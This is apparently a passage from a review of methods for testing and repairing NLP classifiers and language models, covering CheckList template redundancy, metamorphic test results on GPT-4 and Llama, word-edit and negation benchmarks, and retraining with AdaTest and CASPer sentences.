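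Each person wrote comments for their own political side and, by role-playing, for the other side. Six other raters then judged whether they could imagine posting the comments written for their own side. They said they could about twice as often when the writer belonged to that side as when the writer was role-playing. So a tester from outside a group is more likely to write invalid tests about it, whatever tool they use.

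The fivefold and tenfold gains are in the number of failing sentences. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed invalid tests and near-duplicates from the expert results, but a tool that keeps producing variations on a known failure will still score well. Chen and Besenk instead measure the time a method takes to reach its first verified failure, which repetition can't inflate.

### How much of a template suite is redundant

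Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, looked for redundant tests by examining what happens inside the classifier. Their method divides the range of each number computed in the network into bins. A sentence adds to the coverage if it puts some number into a bin that no earlier sentence has reached:

coverage = (word bins reached + λ × attention bins reached) / (all word bins + λ × all attention bins)

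Word bins are for the numbers that represent each word, and attention bins are for the numbers that set how strongly one word influences another. The weight λ balances the two. With a learned mask, a bin counts as reached only if it is for a word or word pair that matters to the task. The program then drops any sentence that adds too little coverage. In one example, it keeps "I liked the cabin crew" and drops "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft".

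On 23 of CheckList's sentiment tests, the filter removed an average of 64% of the sentences for BERT and 63% for RoBERTa. For BERT, it removed 85% of the sentences built on "used to" and "but now", compared with only 10% of those with typos. Most sentences from a typical template therefore trigger much the same internal steps in the classifier as earlier ones. This fits the user study, where far more examples exposed few extra bugs.

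Sekhon and colleagues also report that the smaller suites have higher failure rates, by an average of 13.78 percentage points for BERT and 7.29 for RoBERTa. These averages use the highest failure rate for each test across ten thresholds. A strict threshold may leave only a few sentences, which is probably how BERT's failure rate on changed names rose from 5.14% to 100%. Averaged over all ten thresholds, the failure rate rose by 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 for RoBERTa.

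Deleting sentences at random would also leave the failure rate roughly unchanged, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. Because the suite is 63% smaller and has a similar failure rate, well over half of the failing sentences are gone. This does no harm if they all came from the same fault, but Sekhon and colleagues don't check whether every fault still has a failing test. Some faults may not, because two sentences that look interchangeable can get different answers, as in the example of "like" and "liked".

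The mask made little difference, since coverage measured without it removed about as many sentences. Both versions, like the gradient methods, need access to the network's internal values. Running a few thousand short sentences takes little compute anyway, so a smaller suite is more useful when people have to read the failures.

### Half a million tests on three older language models

Cho and colleagues ran far more tests than any of these studies. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations from the 44 that defined them. They then applied 36 of these to sentiment, inference, question answering and relation extraction (naming how two things in a text are related), using 1,000 inputs from a standard dataset for each task.

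The models were the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2. Their results don't show how 2026 models would perform. *LLMORPH* and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a commentary from the same group, report the same 561,267 test runs on four datasets, so the three publications count as one piece of evidence.

GPT-4 failed 14% of the tests, Llama 18% and Hermes 21%. The kind of change mattered more than the model:

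| Change | Expected answer | Failure rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | same | 17 |
| Replace words with synonyms | same | 19 |
| Add keyboard errors | same | 21 |
| Replace words with antonyms | different | 27 |
| Remove keywords | different | 39 |

The last two rows probably contain many tests in which the change did not alter the correct answer. The 25% failure rate on sentiment also needs careful reading, because the models returned scores rather than labels and the program allowed a difference of only 0.1 between scores that should match. A model could therefore fail a test without its score switching between positive and negative.

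The researchers checked by hand three failures from each combination of model, task and relation (they give the total as 937 in one place and 967 in another). Rare kinds of failure therefore counted as much as common ones, so the 62% found to be real is an average over kinds of test. If 62% of all failures were real, about 11% of the tests would have exposed a real error, compared with the reported failure rate of 18%.

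Language models can give different answers to the same input, so Cho and colleagues ran the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times, and 62% failed at least six times. Keeping only the failures that recur every time wouldn't separate real failures from false alarms, because 21% of the failures people had confirmed as real recurred every time, compared with 23% of the false alarms. Among false alarms caused by a bad change to the text, 46% recurred every time. These tests are wrong on every run, so a model that keeps giving the same reasonable answer keeps failing them.

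### Word changes and negation on models of 2026

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested typed decision models, mainly TypeSafe's Jev 1.13.0. These models answer a question about a text with a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale, so they work as classifiers and don't generate text.

A search program edited texts that Jev had answered correctly, trying to change its answers. Language models then reviewed the edited texts and removed those whose correct answer had changed. The table shows the results for wording changes.

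| Edit | Queries allowed per question | Edits kept by the review, % | Correct answers changed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1,024 | 73 | 24.1 |
| Synonyms | 256 | 69 | 9.1 |
| Paraphrase of one passage | 64 | 93 | 8.0 |

Jev gave a wrong answer to only 0.17% of repeated, unedited questions, so random variation does not explain these rates. The search does much of the work, however. When Hu and colleagues took only the first edit proposed, the three kinds together changed 0.8% of the answers in a sample, which is the familiar gap between average-case and worst-case tests. (The benchmark's overall figure of 46.3% comes mainly from arguments and commands inserted into the text, so it isn't a rate for changes of wording.)

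Hu and colleagues conclude that small edits have little effect on the model. Jev's 9.1% for synonyms lies within the range of success rates that TextFooler reached under Morris and colleagues' strict limits, so much of the apparent progress since TextFooler's attacks on BERT may come from removing invalid tests. Because the texts, searches and checks all differ, we can't tell from these figures whether Jev handles synonyms better than BERT did.

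The synonym edits made against Jev also changed between 3.2% and 10.4% of the correct answers from each of eight open decision models. A search aimed at each model would probably find more edits that change its answers.

Negation still causes errors. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 open decision models by changing the question but not the text. Most of its 12,000 tests rely on laws of probability, so they can be scored without knowing the correct answers. For instance, the probabilities of "yes" to a question and to its negation should add up to 1, to within 0.05. When the negated question began "Is it false that", only 7% of the pairs passed on average.

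A model that gives a question 0.9 and its negation 0.2 fails the test even if both values are on the correct side of 0.5, so the 93% figure is not the share of answers that were wrong. Passing the tests does not show that a model is good, either. Feng included a dummy model that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability. It scored 89.4% on the tests as a whole, above the best real model's 83.9%, although its accuracy was 39.8%.

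### Repairing one fault and causing another

A failed test in ordinary software usually leads developers to a particular piece of code. *From Untestable to Testable* points out that in a language model, the cause may lie among billions of parameters trained on data the tester has never seen. Developers can sometimes work around the fault by changing the prompt or filtering the output. With a classifier, they can also add the failed tests and their expected labels to the training data and retrain the model.

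Ribeiro and Lundberg compared two sources of sentences for such repairs, using RoBERTa classifiers for duplicate questions and sentiment. They grouped CheckList's tests into topics and called a topic broken if the classifier failed more than 20% of its tests. At the start, 22 of the 53 duplicate-question topics and 11 of the 39 sentiment topics were broken.

One experiment covered six topics that the classifier failed on in each of two tasks, detecting duplicate questions and classifying sentiment. The classifier was retrained on either 50 template sentences per topic or a similar number from AdaTest. The AdaTest user began with five examples, retrained the classifier, looked for new failures and repeated this until failures became hard to find, which took about three rounds for duplicate questions and four for sentiment.

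Training on the template sentences and training on AdaTest's sentences both fixed topics, but the template sentences often broke other topics, while AdaTest's hardly ever did. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent after training on all six topics. PAWS is a difficult set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, and DynaSent is a difficult sentiment dataset.

| Test data | Before repair | Template sentences | AdaTest sentences |
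|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

On ordinary questions the two repairs look the same. On PAWS they are more than 20 points apart.

Repairing the classifier on one topic introduced a new error. The training sentences for that topic correctly label "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable" as duplicates. After training on them, the classifier also treated questions about becoming "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. It had learned a pattern of words instead of the meaning, and none of the CheckList topics tests for exactly that mistake.

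AdaTest's advantage comes partly from testing the model again after each repair. Repairing the model with only the first round of AdaTest's sentences also tended to cause failures on other topics, even though those sentences were more varied than the template's.

Ribeiro and Lundberg also tried repairing a duplicate-question classifier with labelled sentences from Polyjuice. Thousands of these sentences repaired two topics and broke one, while about 250 from AdaTest repaired eleven and broke none. Accuracy on PAWS was 37.8% with Polyjuice, below the unrepaired classifier's 44.4%. Since nobody had aimed the Polyjuice sentences at these faults, the result is better evidence that aiming helps than that AdaTest is the better generator.

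The most practical evidence comes from a team building a classifier to find tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write training sentences to fix them. With AdaTest, two members found many new bugs in an hour, including some they thought they had fixed. One then spent about three hours on repairs. The researchers measured F1 on two new datasets. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed tasks and sentences wrongly marked as tasks. The original classifier scored 51.4 and 54.4, the version trained with the team's GPT-3 sentences scored 65.6 and 66.0, and the AdaTest version scored 77.3 and 76.5. This is only one team, but neither tool had supplied the sentences in the new datasets.

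A repaired model can still have bugs. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes CoDev, a tool that trains a small local model for each concept and looks for sentences on which the local and main models disagree. CoDev was tested on a duplicate-question classifier that AdaTest had repaired for six concepts, and it quickly revealed about five more kinds of bug in each. AdaTest's users stop when they struggle to produce another failure, but they may only have run out of ideas.

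### Why higher accuracy does not validate the tests

Madaan and colleagues used CASPer's sentences to retrain a sentiment classifier based on n-grams (short runs of words). They had CASPer add a place name to each training review and copied the old label, assuming that the sentiment stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.0% on Yelp and from 90.1% to 91.2% on IMDB.

They tested no other generator, and they don't report how many sentences they added or whether they repeated the training. They call the result an improvement in robustness but measured accuracy on a test set. A direct check of robustness would be to change the place names in a set of reviews, count how often this changes the classifier's answer, and compare the counts before and after retraining.

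Extra sentences can help whatever the reason for choosing them. Sekhon and colleagues added 6,541 sentences chosen for their coverage to BERT's sentiment training data, and accuracy rose from 90.22% to 90.41%. The same number of randomly chosen sentences raised it to 90.45%. For duplicate questions, the chosen sentences raised accuracy from 90.91% to 91.03% and the random ones to 90.96%. (In AEON's equal-sized comparison, filtered tests did do better than random ones.)

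Higher accuracy after retraining on generated sentences does not prove that their labels were right. Suppose a developer has 10,000 correctly labelled reviews and adds 2,000 generated ones, 200 of them with the wrong label. Wrong labels make up only 1.7% of the new training set, and the 1,800 correct additions may teach the classifier enough new wording to raise its accuracy anyway. If the developer used the same 2,000 sentences as tests, a perfect classifier would appear to fail 10% of them because of the wrong labels.

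A sentence that makes a poor test can be useful for training. For example, one of CASPer's outputs begins "Me have a group of lads in Brisbane", which few reviewers would write. An n-gram classifier can still learn from its phrases, because the whole sentence doesn't have to make sense.

Lower accuracy after training is also a poor guide to whether the labels are valid. The template used to train the classifier on "more patient" and "less irritable" had correct labels, yet training on six such topics lowered the classifier's accuracy on PAWS by 11.5 points. Checking whether CASPer's copied labels were right would require someone to label a sample of the new reviews without seeing the old labels.
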